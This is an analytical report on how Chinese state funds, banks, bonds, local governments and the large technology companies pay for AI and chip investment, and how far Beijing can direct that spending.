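Wang also interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, and found that fund managers in Beijing have a 20-year horizon, but those who later handle the money want results much sooner. National managers pass it to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private investors usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. They also often require a company to invest some of the money in their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity contracts let investors demand their money back with interest if a company misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. A laboratory funded on such terms would have to put products and a stock-market listing ahead of long research projects.

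### Loans and bonds

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, lends at low interest rates to commercial banks that have lent to technology companies or for equipment upgrades. In May 2025 it raised the limit on this lending program to 800 billion yuan ($119 billion). The commercial banks still choose the borrowers and bear any losses, and AI is one of many fields that qualify.

Policy banks sometimes buy shares instead of lending. A China Development Bank vehicle took 14% of the Hua Hong company in Wuxi, alongside the Big Fund's 15%. Banks, the science ministry and local governments have also set up technology funds worth more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), a ministry official said in Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

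A single purchase can combine several of these sources. In 2025 a group of Chinese investors took control of Compart, a Singapore company that makes gas-flow parts for chipmaking machines, using 2.17 billion yuan of their own and a 1 billion yuan bank loan. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports that a Big Fund vehicle has since become a part-owner of the company behind the purchase. The deal gave Chinese owners an established foreign supplier, but they must repay the loan whether or not Compart helps Chinese chipmakers.

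Companies can also borrow directly from investors by selling technology-innovation bonds, a class of corporate bond for research and high-technology projects. The South Korean news site OhmyNews counted 1,175 issues between January and 6 August 2026, worth about 1.15 trillion yuan ($171 billion). Borrowers paid 1.93% interest on average, only slightly more than the central government pays. They used to spend the proceeds mainly on daily operations and equipment, but now put more into computing infrastructure, research facilities and factories. The longest bonds run for 40 years. One issue in 2026 was the first to fund a data centre dedicated to AI.

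Bonds like these could pay for much of the physical part of an AGI effort. A state telecom operator can sell them and repay them from its customers' phone bills. An AI laboratory with little revenue would need a guarantor, probably the state. A 40-year bond is an odd match even for a data centre, because the accelerators will be obsolete decades before the last repayment. OhmyNews points out that bondholders end up with the loss if customers don't come.

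### Why the headline sizes mislead

| Channel | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third round | 344 | 51 | Pledges, some payable over ten years |
| National AI fund | 60 | 9 | Pledges, partly out of the Big Fund |
| National venture-capital guidance fund | 1,000 | 149 | 100 of central money and a target for the rest |
| Central-bank technology lending | 800 | 119 | A ceiling on loans to banks, as of May 2025 |
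| Technology-innovation bonds, to 6 August 2026 | 1,148 | 171 | Debts that companies must repay |

The figures add up to 3.35 trillion yuan, or $500 billion, but no one in the Chinese government has that much to spend on AI. About a third of it is company debt for all kinds of technology, and more than a quarter is money that the venture fund's sponsors hope to raise from others.

Outside investors often bring less than the sponsors planned. Wang cites a count of 2,023 Chinese guidance funds that aimed to raise 10.39 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) by the end of 2024 and had commitments for 6.44 trillion, or 62%. Those commitments are promises rather than money paid in.

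Funds that invest in other funds inflate the totals further. In January 2026 three Shanghai state funds chose 17 smaller funds for chips, biomedicine and AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) says the three would contribute 4.71 billion yuan and the smaller funds would total 22.89 billion. Adding the two figures to get 27.6 billion would count the 4.71 billion twice, because the smaller funds' total already includes it. Another Shanghai chip fund grew from 0.5 to 6 billion yuan, and China Economic Review's *Shanghai boosts major chip index fund 11-fold* shows that 4.5 billion of the increase came from a different state fund.

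Bank funding overlaps with other state funding. Agricultural Bank of China pledged 21.5 billion yuan to the Big Fund. In September 2026 it announced that it would sell up to 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) of new shares to the finance ministry and the state tobacco company to strengthen its capital, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese banks plan A-share placements to boost core capital* (2026). The ministry thus pays into the Big Fund directly and also supports a bank that pays into it. TrendForce's report on SMIC South probably contains a similar double count. It names six state banks as investors beside the Big Fund, but 聯合新聞網 does not list them among the new shareholders, so their money most likely came through the fund.

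### The state as an owner of AI companies

State money came to dominate Chinese venture capital partly because other investors left. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of total deal value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Beijing's crackdown on internet companies and tighter finance rules also drove away private Chinese money. In 2024, when venture funds raised less than in almost any year of the previous decade, state-owned investors supplied 82% of their new capital.

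The most important state stake for an AGI effort is in DeepSeek, held by the National AI Industry Investment Fund. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that he puts basic research and the development of AGI ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in its first funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, give up voting rights and stay in for five years. The state fund was the one exception. It invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

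DeepSeek has never announced the round, so the size of the state's stake is unknown. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* calculates the price from another investor's disclosure that it paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265%, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion). If the AI fund had put its entire 60 billion yuan into DeepSeek at that price, it would own about 17%, but it also has other companies to support.

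DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in a second round in October 2026. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, and many others had state backing, Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reported. The investors included some of China's most powerful state institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek still has far less money than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

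DeepSeek is the closest thing in China to a state-backed AGI laboratory, but the state does not direct it. Liang set its goal before the state invested, and he appears to have kept control. The AI fund's votes give officials a say in the company's decisions and probably a good knowledge of its plans. Officials could use both later if Beijing decided to direct the work.

### What earlier state investment achieved

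Some of the Big Fund's companies have done very well. Its second round owns about 8.7% of CXMT, which makes DRAM, the main working memory in computers and the type of chip used to make high-bandwidth memory. CXMT's revenue rose 156% in 2025 to 61.8 billion yuan ($9.2 billion) and reached 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 聯合新聞網 reports. By late 2025 the company had 7.7% of the world DRAM market, the fourth-largest share. High memory prices probably explain part of that growth, and CXMT had other backers, so the fund was not solely responsible for it.

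Other investments went badly. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017 with support from a district government, promised to build an advanced chip factory for about 128 billion yuan ($19 billion). It ran out of money in 2020 and left the local authorities with an unfinished site. That year Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate part-owned by Tsinghua University, defaulted on its bonds after years of buying companies with borrowed money. New owners took it over in 2022. YMTC, which Unigroup had controlled, survived, and the Big Fund's first two rounds now hold about 23% of it.

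Corruption investigations that began in July 2022 also brought down several of the Big Fund's executives, including Ding Wenwu, its former general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president. Both were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a summary of reporting by Caixin. Investors quoted there expect more caution in the third round as a result. Caution may reduce theft, but it also makes officials slower to approve a large, uncertain bet such as an AGI effort.

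*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares the AI companies backed by Chinese government venture funds with those backed by private ones. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors often invested after the government did. Weak companies can grow quickly in percentage terms because they start small, and a government investor may bring public contracts as well as cash. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that state venture capital is simply wasted.

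### Is waste the price of building an industry?

Wang argues that the Chinese system wastes capital and builds strong industries at the same time. Subsidies helped about 500 electric-vehicle ventures start between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to make cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than any other company. Wang sees the same pattern in AI. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and the price war that followed cut the cost of using them by more than 90%.

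A reasonable defence of the Big Fund is that nobody knows in advance which Chinese company will build a working substitute for a foreign chipmaking tool. Paying several to try raises the chance that one succeeds, and Beijing has the money to cover the failures.

The defence is weaker for AI laboratories. Carmakers could order more steel and batteries, but Chinese AI developers cannot get all the accelerators they want, so chips used to train many similar models are unavailable to the best laboratory. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called the rush of models a significant waste of resources, "particularly computing power". Wang reports that many data centres built in the boom have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. Industrial policy aims for cheap models and high exports, and a country could have both without leading in research.

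DeepSeek's history also counts against the idea that broad state funding finds the best laboratories. Liang built it with money from his hedge fund and for years refused outside investors. The national AI fund bought in only when the company was worth about $50 billion. State funds can make a successful laboratory much larger, but in this case a private hedge fund took the early risk.

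## Can indebted local governments still contribute?

Local governments do most of China's public spending. In 2025 they spent 24.4 trillion yuan (about $3.6 trillion) through the general public budget, or 85% of the national total, according to the Chinese text of the finance ministry's budget report, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026). Their own taxes and fees covered only half of that. The central government transferred another 10.2 trillion yuan, and the rest came from savings, other accounts and new borrowing.

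For many years local governments paid for roads, industrial parks and new industries with money from outside this budget. They sold rights to use land and borrowed off their books through local government financing vehicles, which are companies they own and use to fund public projects. Both sources have shrunk.

### Less money from land

Land sales brought in 1.85 trillion yuan (about $276 billion) in the first ten months of 2026, 25.8% less than a year earlier, according to 央视新闻's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026). The drop of about 640 billion yuan is eight times what Tencent invested in 2025. Reuters' *China’s January-to-September fiscal revenue up 5.1% year on year* (2026) attributes the decline to the property slump that began in mid-2021.

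October's jump in land sales may lift revenue for a few months as buyers pay, but it doesn't show that demand has returned. Sales of residential land in 300 cities rose 89% from a year earlier to 376 billion yuan, according to *300城宅地出让金大增近9成！10月土地市场有何信号？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). But cities had put far more land on the market in September, and buyers paid on average only 1.5% above the starting price, the smallest premium in recent years. Cities then offered 46% less new land in October than a year earlier.

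A city can't spend all of its land income freely either, because it has to compensate the previous occupants and prepare the sites. Local governments' land-related spending in the same ten months was 2.79 trillion yuan, about 940 billion more than they earned from land. They presumably covered part of the difference with bonds.

Caixin Global's *China’s Local Fiscal Recovery Hides Scramble to Plug Budget Holes* (2026) found that provinces were raising cash from state-owned assets to replace lost land revenue. A province can sell an asset only once, so this is a poor basis for a programme that needs new chips every year.

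### What local governments owe

Official local government debt reached 61.0 trillion yuan (about $9.1 trillion) at the end of October 2026, according to finance ministry data reported in 每日经济新闻's *财政部：前10个月全国发行新增地方政府债券45777亿元* (2026). Ten months earlier it was 54.8 trillion yuan. Local governments paid 1.33 trillion yuan ($199 billion) in interest on their bonds over those ten months, more than three times the yearly cost of the draft data-centre plan that Bloomberg described.

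The official debt total leaves out most of what the financing vehicles owe. Beijing accepts responsibility only for the part it classes as hidden government debt. At the end of 2025, official debt was 69% of GDP and the IMF's augmented measure was 127%, a difference of about 81 trillion yuan ($12 trillion).

Some of that difference belongs to state investment funds, so the vehicles owed at most 81 trillion yuan. Continuum Economics' *China LGFV Repair Rather Than Reboot* describes vehicle debt as the largest part of the IMF's measure. If so, vehicle debt must exceed official local debt, which puts it between 55 and 81 trillion yuan. On these figures, local governments and their companies together owed at least twice the official amount.

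### How the debt swap works

In late 2024 Beijing began a programme to replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds. Suppose a city's financing vehicle owes a bank 1 billion yuan at 4.5% interest, due in two years. The city sells a 15-year bond at 2% and uses the proceeds to repay the bank. The interest bill drops from 45 million yuan a year to 20 million, and the city has 15 years instead of two to repay the principal. It still owes 1 billion yuan, but the debt now appears in the official statistics.

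The example is invented, but its terms are close to the real ones. Local governments issued 2 trillion yuan of swap bonds in 2025, and the finance ministry reports that their interest costs on the replaced debt fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Bonds of all kinds that they sold in the first ten months of 2026 ran for 15.2 years on average and paid 2.00%. They issued about 2.8 trillion yuan of swap bonds in the first eleven months of 2026 (陈 2026, *今年地方政府举债再次突破10万亿元*). Much of the rise in official debt during 2026 therefore comes from replacing older debt with these bonds.

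If the swap lowers the interest rate on the whole 10 trillion yuan of debt by 2.5 percentage points, local governments will pay about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) less in interest each year. That would help, but their land revenue fell by more than twice that amount in ten months of 2026. They can't spend the proceeds of the swap bonds on anything new, because the ministry requires them to keep that money in separate accounts.

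The swap also comes with tighter control. Officials want to clear the hidden debt by 2028 and to end the vehicles' role as government borrowers by June 2027, according to Securities Times' *Localization of debt new trend* (2026). Yicai has reported that the number of vehicles is already down by more than 90%. That drop is a poor measure of how much debt remains, because a vehicle can give up its government role and still owe its old debts. But with fewer vehicles, a city can no longer easily borrow off the books for a large computing centre.

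### What local governments still do for AI

Special-purpose bonds are now local governments' main legal way to borrow for new projects. *前10月地方债发行超9万亿元* (陈, 2026) reports that local governments sold about 3.9 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds in the first ten months of 2026, and that about 1.2 trillion of that went to hidden debt and overdue bills. The other 2.7 trillion yuan ($400 billion) paid for projects, mainly industrial parks, transport, land reserves, housing, hospitals, schools and water works.

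Computing centres qualify for some of this money. In autumn 2026 the finance ministry let local governments sell an extra 250 billion yuan of project bonds before the end of the year. New projects should concentrate on six kinds of network: computing power, water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. If the six shared the whole amount equally, computing would get about 42 billion yuan ($6 billion), roughly half of Tencent's investment in 2025. The actual amount is probably smaller because projects already under way come first.

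Local governments also spread these bonds thinly. The 2025 quota of 4.4 trillion yuan supported more than 48,000 projects, an average of no more than 92 million yuan ($14 million) each. The governments need projects that earn enough to repay the bonds, which is a problem for partly idle data centres.

A city can subsidise a data-centre company by selling it land below the market price, which takes less cash up front than paying it directly. The city may forgo some income from the sale, but with so few buyers for residential land, it gives up little by offering a site on its outskirts.

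Cities also buy stakes in AI companies through guidance funds, most of which are local. Wang puts the capital committed to all Chinese guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.15 trillion) by the end of 2024, and reports that nearly a quarter of their investment between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI. Several cities can invest in the same company. The robot maker Unitree is based in Hangzhou, but its owners include funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

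Unitree also shows the weakness of this kind of funding for an AGI effort. After the industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in 2023, local officials backed the industry, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. A city that buys a stake in a robot company can get a factory in return, but a frontier laboratory has less to offer because it employs few people and its chips may be in another province.

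Some cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, issue compute vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented computing time. Suppose a hypothetical city pays 40% of the bill, up to a limit of 10 million yuan. It would cover 8 million yuan of a start-up's 20 million yuan ($3 million) bill. For a large developer with a bill of 2 billion yuan, it would pay 10 million, or 0.5% of the total, instead of the 800 million it would owe without the limit.

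Vouchers on such terms help small companies experiment, but they do little for a laboratory that trains frontier models. They can bring customers to idle machines, but they do not add accelerators, so when chips are scarce they may only help one company outbid another.

### Shanghai and Guizhou

Local debt affects rich and poor places very differently. Shanghai's figures for 2025 come from two documents by the city's finance bureau (上海市财政局), *上海市2025年地方政府债务相关情况表* and *关于上海市2025年市级决算及2026年上半年预算执行情况的报告* (2026).

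| 2025 | Shanghai | All local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Own revenue | 850 billion yuan | 12.2 trillion yuan |
| Budget spending | 998 billion yuan | 24.4 trillion yuan |
| Share of spending covered by own revenue | 85% | 50% |
| Official debt at year's end | 1.04 trillion yuan | 54.8 trillion yuan |
| Debt as a multiple of own revenue | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Shanghai paid 27.6 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) in interest, about 3% of its revenue. It ended the year 103 billion yuan ($15 billion) below its debt limit, a gap larger than Tencent's capital expenditure for 2025. The finance ministry decides how much of this unused borrowing room local governments may use. With the ministry's approval, Shanghai could pay for a large cluster by itself, though it would have to give up other projects to stay under the limit.

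Guizhou, in the south-west, has long been one of China's poorest provinces and is among its most indebted. It is also one of the country's main sites for data centres. Its computing capacity had passed 90 exaflops by 2025, most of it for AI, according to *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026). That would be about 6% of the national figure for that year if both figures use the same number format.

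A weak budget limits what a province can pay towards a computing cluster, but others can still build one there. Guizhou didn't need to be rich to host large campuses, because China's big cloud companies built them. The province offers land and electricity, and the companies' decisions about where to expand now affect which inland provinces get investment. Inner Mongolia, which also hosts a national computing hub, had lower revenue in 2025 because of commodity prices, according to a Securities Times survey of provincial budgets.

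### Does local debt rule out a national effort?

There is a serious case that debt limits what local governments can contribute. They led much of the recent data-centre boom, and many no longer have the money to lead another. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, finds that weak revenue, compulsory social spending, off-budget debts and stricter borrowing rules have made many of them cautious, especially at the lower levels.

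Even approved budgets can overstate what the state will spend. 袁, 汪 and colleagues (2026), in *前瞻2026年全国两会*, found that combined central and local spending from the two largest accounts fell 2.16 trillion yuan ($322 billion) short of plan in 2025. Infrastructure investment fell 5.1% in the first ten months of 2026, according to 經濟通's *【聚焦數據】內地首10月固定資產投資同比下降8.1%，降幅大於預期*.

In the same figures, investment in information transmission, which covers telecom and internet infrastructure, rose 32% while infrastructure investment as a whole shrank. The statistics don't show who paid, but state telecom operators and technology companies probably funded much of it. Digital construction can evidently grow fast while local governments cut back.

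Beijing is also taking over part of the local burden. The central government's own spending rose 5.4% in the first ten months of 2026, while local spending rose only 0.2%. In *前10月财政收入平稳增长 投资于人支出增长较快*, 韦 (2026) interprets this difference as a deliberate effort to relieve the provinces. The central government can borrow for a cluster and pass the money to the province that hosts it, as it already does with most of its ultra-long bonds. The province then needs a site and competent officials, but it doesn't need to be able to borrow.

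The draft data-centre plan would cost about 395 billion yuan a year. That is only 1.6% of local governments' 2025 budget spending, but they would still struggle to free up that much. The finance ministry requires them to put basic welfare, public wages and the running of government offices first, and some poorer counties need help to pay even for those.

Local governments don't seem to be shifting money towards research on their own, either. Combined central and local spending on science and technology rose only 0.5% in the first ten months of 2026. If central spending grew by the budgeted 10%, local spending must have fallen.

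Local debt therefore rules out a national effort only if that effort depends on provinces and cities to pay, as much of the data-centre boom did. If Beijing pays, local debt matters mainly because any rescue of the provinces would draw on Beijing's capacity to borrow, which the effort would also need.

Central funding might suit an AGI effort better than local funding, because a government that wants one very large cluster loses little if many cities can no longer afford small ones. When local governments paid for data centres, many built their own and hoped that customers would come. Balavadze reports that Beijing has since barred local governments from taking part in smaller projects and now requires developers to sign up buyers for the computing power in advance.

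## How much do China's technology companies spend on AI, and can the state direct it?

Four companies make much of China's private investment in AI. Alibaba runs online shops and a large cloud business, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and Baidu runs a search engine. All four develop AI models. Their combined capital spending in 2026 will probably exceed the yearly cost of the draft data-centre plan that Bloomberg described, so the state's power over them matters at least as much as its own budget.

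### What the companies spend

| Capital expenditure, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (years starting in April) | 86 | 126 | 118 in the first six months |
| Tencent | 77 | 79 | 166 in the first nine months |
| ByteDance | about 80 | 150 to 170 | 400 to 500 under discussion |
| Baidu | 8 | 7 in the first half | about 40 forecast |

The Tencent and Alibaba rows are the most reliable because both companies publish their spending. Tencent's results show that it spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and over six times what it spent in the same quarter a year earlier. 研外之意's *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本* reports that Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that it spent 50.5 billion ($7.5 billion) in the September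 quarter. The September figure was 60% higher than a year before but 25% lower than in the previous quarter. Purchases of this kind arrive in large batches, so spending in one quarter doesn't reliably predict spending in the next.

Alibaba is also spending faster than it planned. In November 2025 it planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. If the three years began in April 2025, it had spent 64% of that amount by the halfway point.

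ByteDance is unlisted and publishes no such accounts, so the figures in its row are much less certain. The 2024 figure is an estimate by the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities. For 2025, Asianet Newsable (2025) relays a Financial Times figure of 150 billion yuan, while Bloomberg's sources put the total at about $25 billion, or 168 billion yuan.

ByteDance raised its spending plan for 2026 from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion in May, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Part of that increase reflected higher memory chip prices rather than extra capacity. Bloomberg's sources later gave a figure of 400 to 500 billion yuan ($60 billion to $75 billion), but stressed that the company revises such figures at least every quarter, as The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) reports.

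Baidu's figure for 2026 is an industry forecast from May, reported in UDN's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026). It deserves some caution, because the same article forecast that Tencent would spend 90 to 100 billion yuan for the year, and Tencent had already spent 85 billion by the end of June.

Capital expenditure also covers more than AI. Tencent's figure includes servers, software, data centres, land, office parks and some intellectual property. But most of the recent growth must be for computing, because it is so large and the companies explain it so consistently.

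If Alibaba and Tencent keep spending at their recent pace and the Baidu forecast is right, the four companies together would spend about 720 billion yuan ($108 billion) in a year under ByteDance's May plan, or just over 1 trillion yuan ($153 billion) at the top of ByteDance's later range. Even the lower total is nearly twice the $59 billion a year in the draft state plan, but it is a small fraction of what the largest American companies plan to spend.

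### Prepayments and free cash flow

Alibaba and Tencent both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more cash on investments than their businesses generated. A company in that position has to use savings, borrow or sell something.

| July to September 2026, billion yuan | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 | 207.3 |
| Cash from operations | 15.7 | 2.6 |
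| Capital expenditure | 50.5 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | −21.8 | +58.5 |

Tencent generated only 2.6 billion yuan of operating cash in a quarter when it made a profit of 65 billion, because it paid suppliers in advance for computing power. TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) explains that Tencent deducts these prepayments from its operating cash flow and reports its capital expenditure payments of 65.1 billion yuan separately. Free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan and would have been positive 16.9 billion without the prepayments, so the prepayments must have come to about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion).

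Tencent thus paid out about 151 billion yuan ($23 billion) for computing and other investments in three months, nearly twice its headline capital expenditure. Companies normally record advance payments for their own equipment as investment. Tencent recorded these advance payments under operations, so they were probably mostly for rented computing power or other services, though it has not published the contracts. If so, the payments will never count as capital expenditure, and comparisons based on capital expenditure understate what Tencent spends on AI.

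The positive 16.9 billion yuan is also slightly flattering, because Tencent recorded 81.4 billion of capital expenditure but had paid only 65.1 billion by the end of the quarter. If it had paid the full amount by then, free cash flow without the prepayments would have been about 0.6 billion.

Prepayments have the opposite effect at Alibaba. Its cloud customers paid more in advance, which Alibaba (2026) lists among the things that partly offset its higher spending. The company still has to supply the computing power they paid for, so its underlying position is a little weaker than minus 34.5 billion. Baidu (2026) also reports more customer prepayments, and operating cash flow of only 2.8 billion yuan ($420 million). If Baidu spends 40 billion in 2026, or 10 billion a quarter, it will be using up savings too.

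### How long can they keep this up?

Alibaba had 488 billion yuan ($73 billion) in cash and investments that it could sell quickly at the end of September 2026. Its free cash flow over the previous six months was minus 79 billion yuan. At that rate the money would last about three years. After subtracting its debts, Alibaba had 220 billion yuan ($32.9 billion), according to *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. That would last about 17 months.

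Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. If cash kept flowing out at the recent rate until the end of June that year, the company would need another 277 billion yuan ($41 billion). It could pay this from its cash, but it would then have more debt than cash.

In August 2026 Alibaba launched a $10 billion (67 billion yuan) share sale to pay for computing infrastructure and AI data centres. It does not have to repay this money, but each existing shareholder now owns a smaller part of the company. The sum equals about five months of its recent cash outflow. Alibaba had also paused its share buybacks, so within a short time it went from returning money to shareholders to asking them for more. It could sell more shares, but its share price fell about 40% in 2026, and a lower price means giving up more of the company to raise the same amount.

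Tencent's position changed faster. At the end of September 2025 it had 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed (Tencent, 2025). This had shrunk to 58.2 billion by June 2026, and by September 2026 it owed 13.7 billion more than it held. That debt is small for a company with quarterly profits above 60 billion yuan. Tencent also owned shares in other listed companies worth 801 billion yuan ($120 billion) in September 2025. Selling them could in principle cover almost three years of outflows at the latest quarter's rate, though selling so many would push their prices down. If Tencent stops making such large prepayments, its ordinary business can roughly pay for capital expenditure at the current level.

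ByteDance is the most ambitious of the four and relies more on profits and loans. It earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources. Its profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as AI spending rose, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that pace it would earn $40 billion for the full year, $20 billion to $35 billion less than the 2026 spending under discussion. The gap in cash is smaller because depreciation on old equipment lowers reported profit but uses no cash.

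A new $29.6 billion bank loan to ByteDance could cover most of the difference for one year. The lenders offered more than $30 billion at a low interest rate, and ByteDance has up to five years to repay the loan, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026). The American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase coordinated it. ByteDance has also discussed spending about $100 billion in 2027 if business is good, which would require a second loan of this kind or much higher profits.

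Smaller AI developers have less income from other businesses to spend on chips. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers listed in Hong Kong, have no games or shopping business. Their shares fell to about a tenth of their earlier highs, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. A state investor would probably find them easier to influence than Tencent or ByteDance.

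The big companies can therefore pay for heavy investment until about 2028, though with smaller reserves than they had in 2025. After that, whether they can keep it up depends on how much customers pay for AI. Alibaba's AI products earn more than $10 billion a year at the current rate, and Wu predicted in August that the company would recover its investment within three years. Martin Lau of Tencent said in November that he expects AI products to become profitable, but that nobody knows when.

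### The turn in late 2026

Reuters reported late in 2026 that Chinese technology companies were moving money they had set aside for Nvidia chips in 2027 to Chinese chips. One source also expected spending to fall that year. The change followed new American restrictions in November on the remote use of advanced chips.

Alibaba has confirmed part of this account. In September it announced that it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, roughly ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Two months later Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower the target, and its capital expenditure with it. TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that he blamed major changes in the rules on computing power in many parts of the world and did not blame a lack of money.

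Wu also said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's heaviest period of investment, as its own chip designer, T-Head, increases supply. That is consistent with a lower target for 2032, because the cuts could fall mainly on foreign data centres and on later years. Wu expects most of Alibaba's model training in 2027 and 2028 to use T-Head's chips, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. The company will lose business in the short run because of the change. Its cloud revenue grew 53% in the latest quarter, but Wu forecast growth of only 30% to 45% for the next financial year.

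Tencent's forecast conflicts with that of Reuters' source. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent told investors its capital expenditure had reached a peak and would stay near that level in the fourth quarter and throughout 2027 before easing in 2028. Four quarters of spending at the latest level would total about 326 billion yuan ($49 billion). Tencent's forecast to its shareholders is better evidence about its own spending than one unnamed source, but the source may be right about the industry as a whole if other companies cut back.

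Tencent said the restrictions would delay its next large model because it can get fewer advanced chips for training. It expected no damage to its cloud revenue, since Chinese chips can run finished models for customers. Companies can therefore keep spending and report healthy cloud sales while training, the work that matters most to a state-directed AGI effort, slows down.

The shift won't give Chinese suppliers more chips to sell. Wu said computing power in China would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

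### Telling companies which chips to buy

Beijing has been most effective at directing companies' AI spending when it tells them what not to buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips but then told their suppliers to stop work. Beijing later held up purchases of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

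It is harder to tell how much the state has done to make companies buy Chinese chips. ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its budget in 2026. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company wanted both to reduce its geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call. A company that expects Washington to cut off its supply would look for Chinese chips even if no official asked it to. In May 2026, Alibaba planned to spend about 70% of its chip budget on domestic products, but it profits from that choice because it owns the chip designer T-Head.

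Such guidance can hinder a company's work, as it did at DeepSeek. In 2025, officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for a new model. According to the Financial Times, the training attempts kept running into technical problems, even with help from Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the model. The state had enough influence to get DeepSeek to try the chips, but the company could still stop using them for training when they did not work.

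Beijing has firmer control where it supplies some of the money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion. The rule guarantees Huawei and its Chinese competitors a market in state-funded data centres.

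The rule also works against an AGI effort in one respect, because a state laboratory that needed the best available chips would have to get an exception or train on weaker ones. A private company that took no state funding could still use whatever foreign chips it had obtained, and the large companies have enough money of their own to decline the state's.

### Small shareholdings, party committees and licences

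The state owns small stakes in some technology companies, often called golden shares, that give it far more influence than their size suggests. In April 2021 an investment company linked to the internet regulator took 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 another state-linked investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

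Both stakes are in businesses that distribute videos, news or other content, which suggests that Beijing wanted the stakes mainly to supervise what people see. A state-appointed director at such a subsidiary can object to its decisions and learn about its plans. But with one vote out of three, the director can't force through a budget, and a subsidiary's board doesn't decide how many accelerators the parent company buys. There is no known case of the state using a golden share to make a company invest in a particular AI project.

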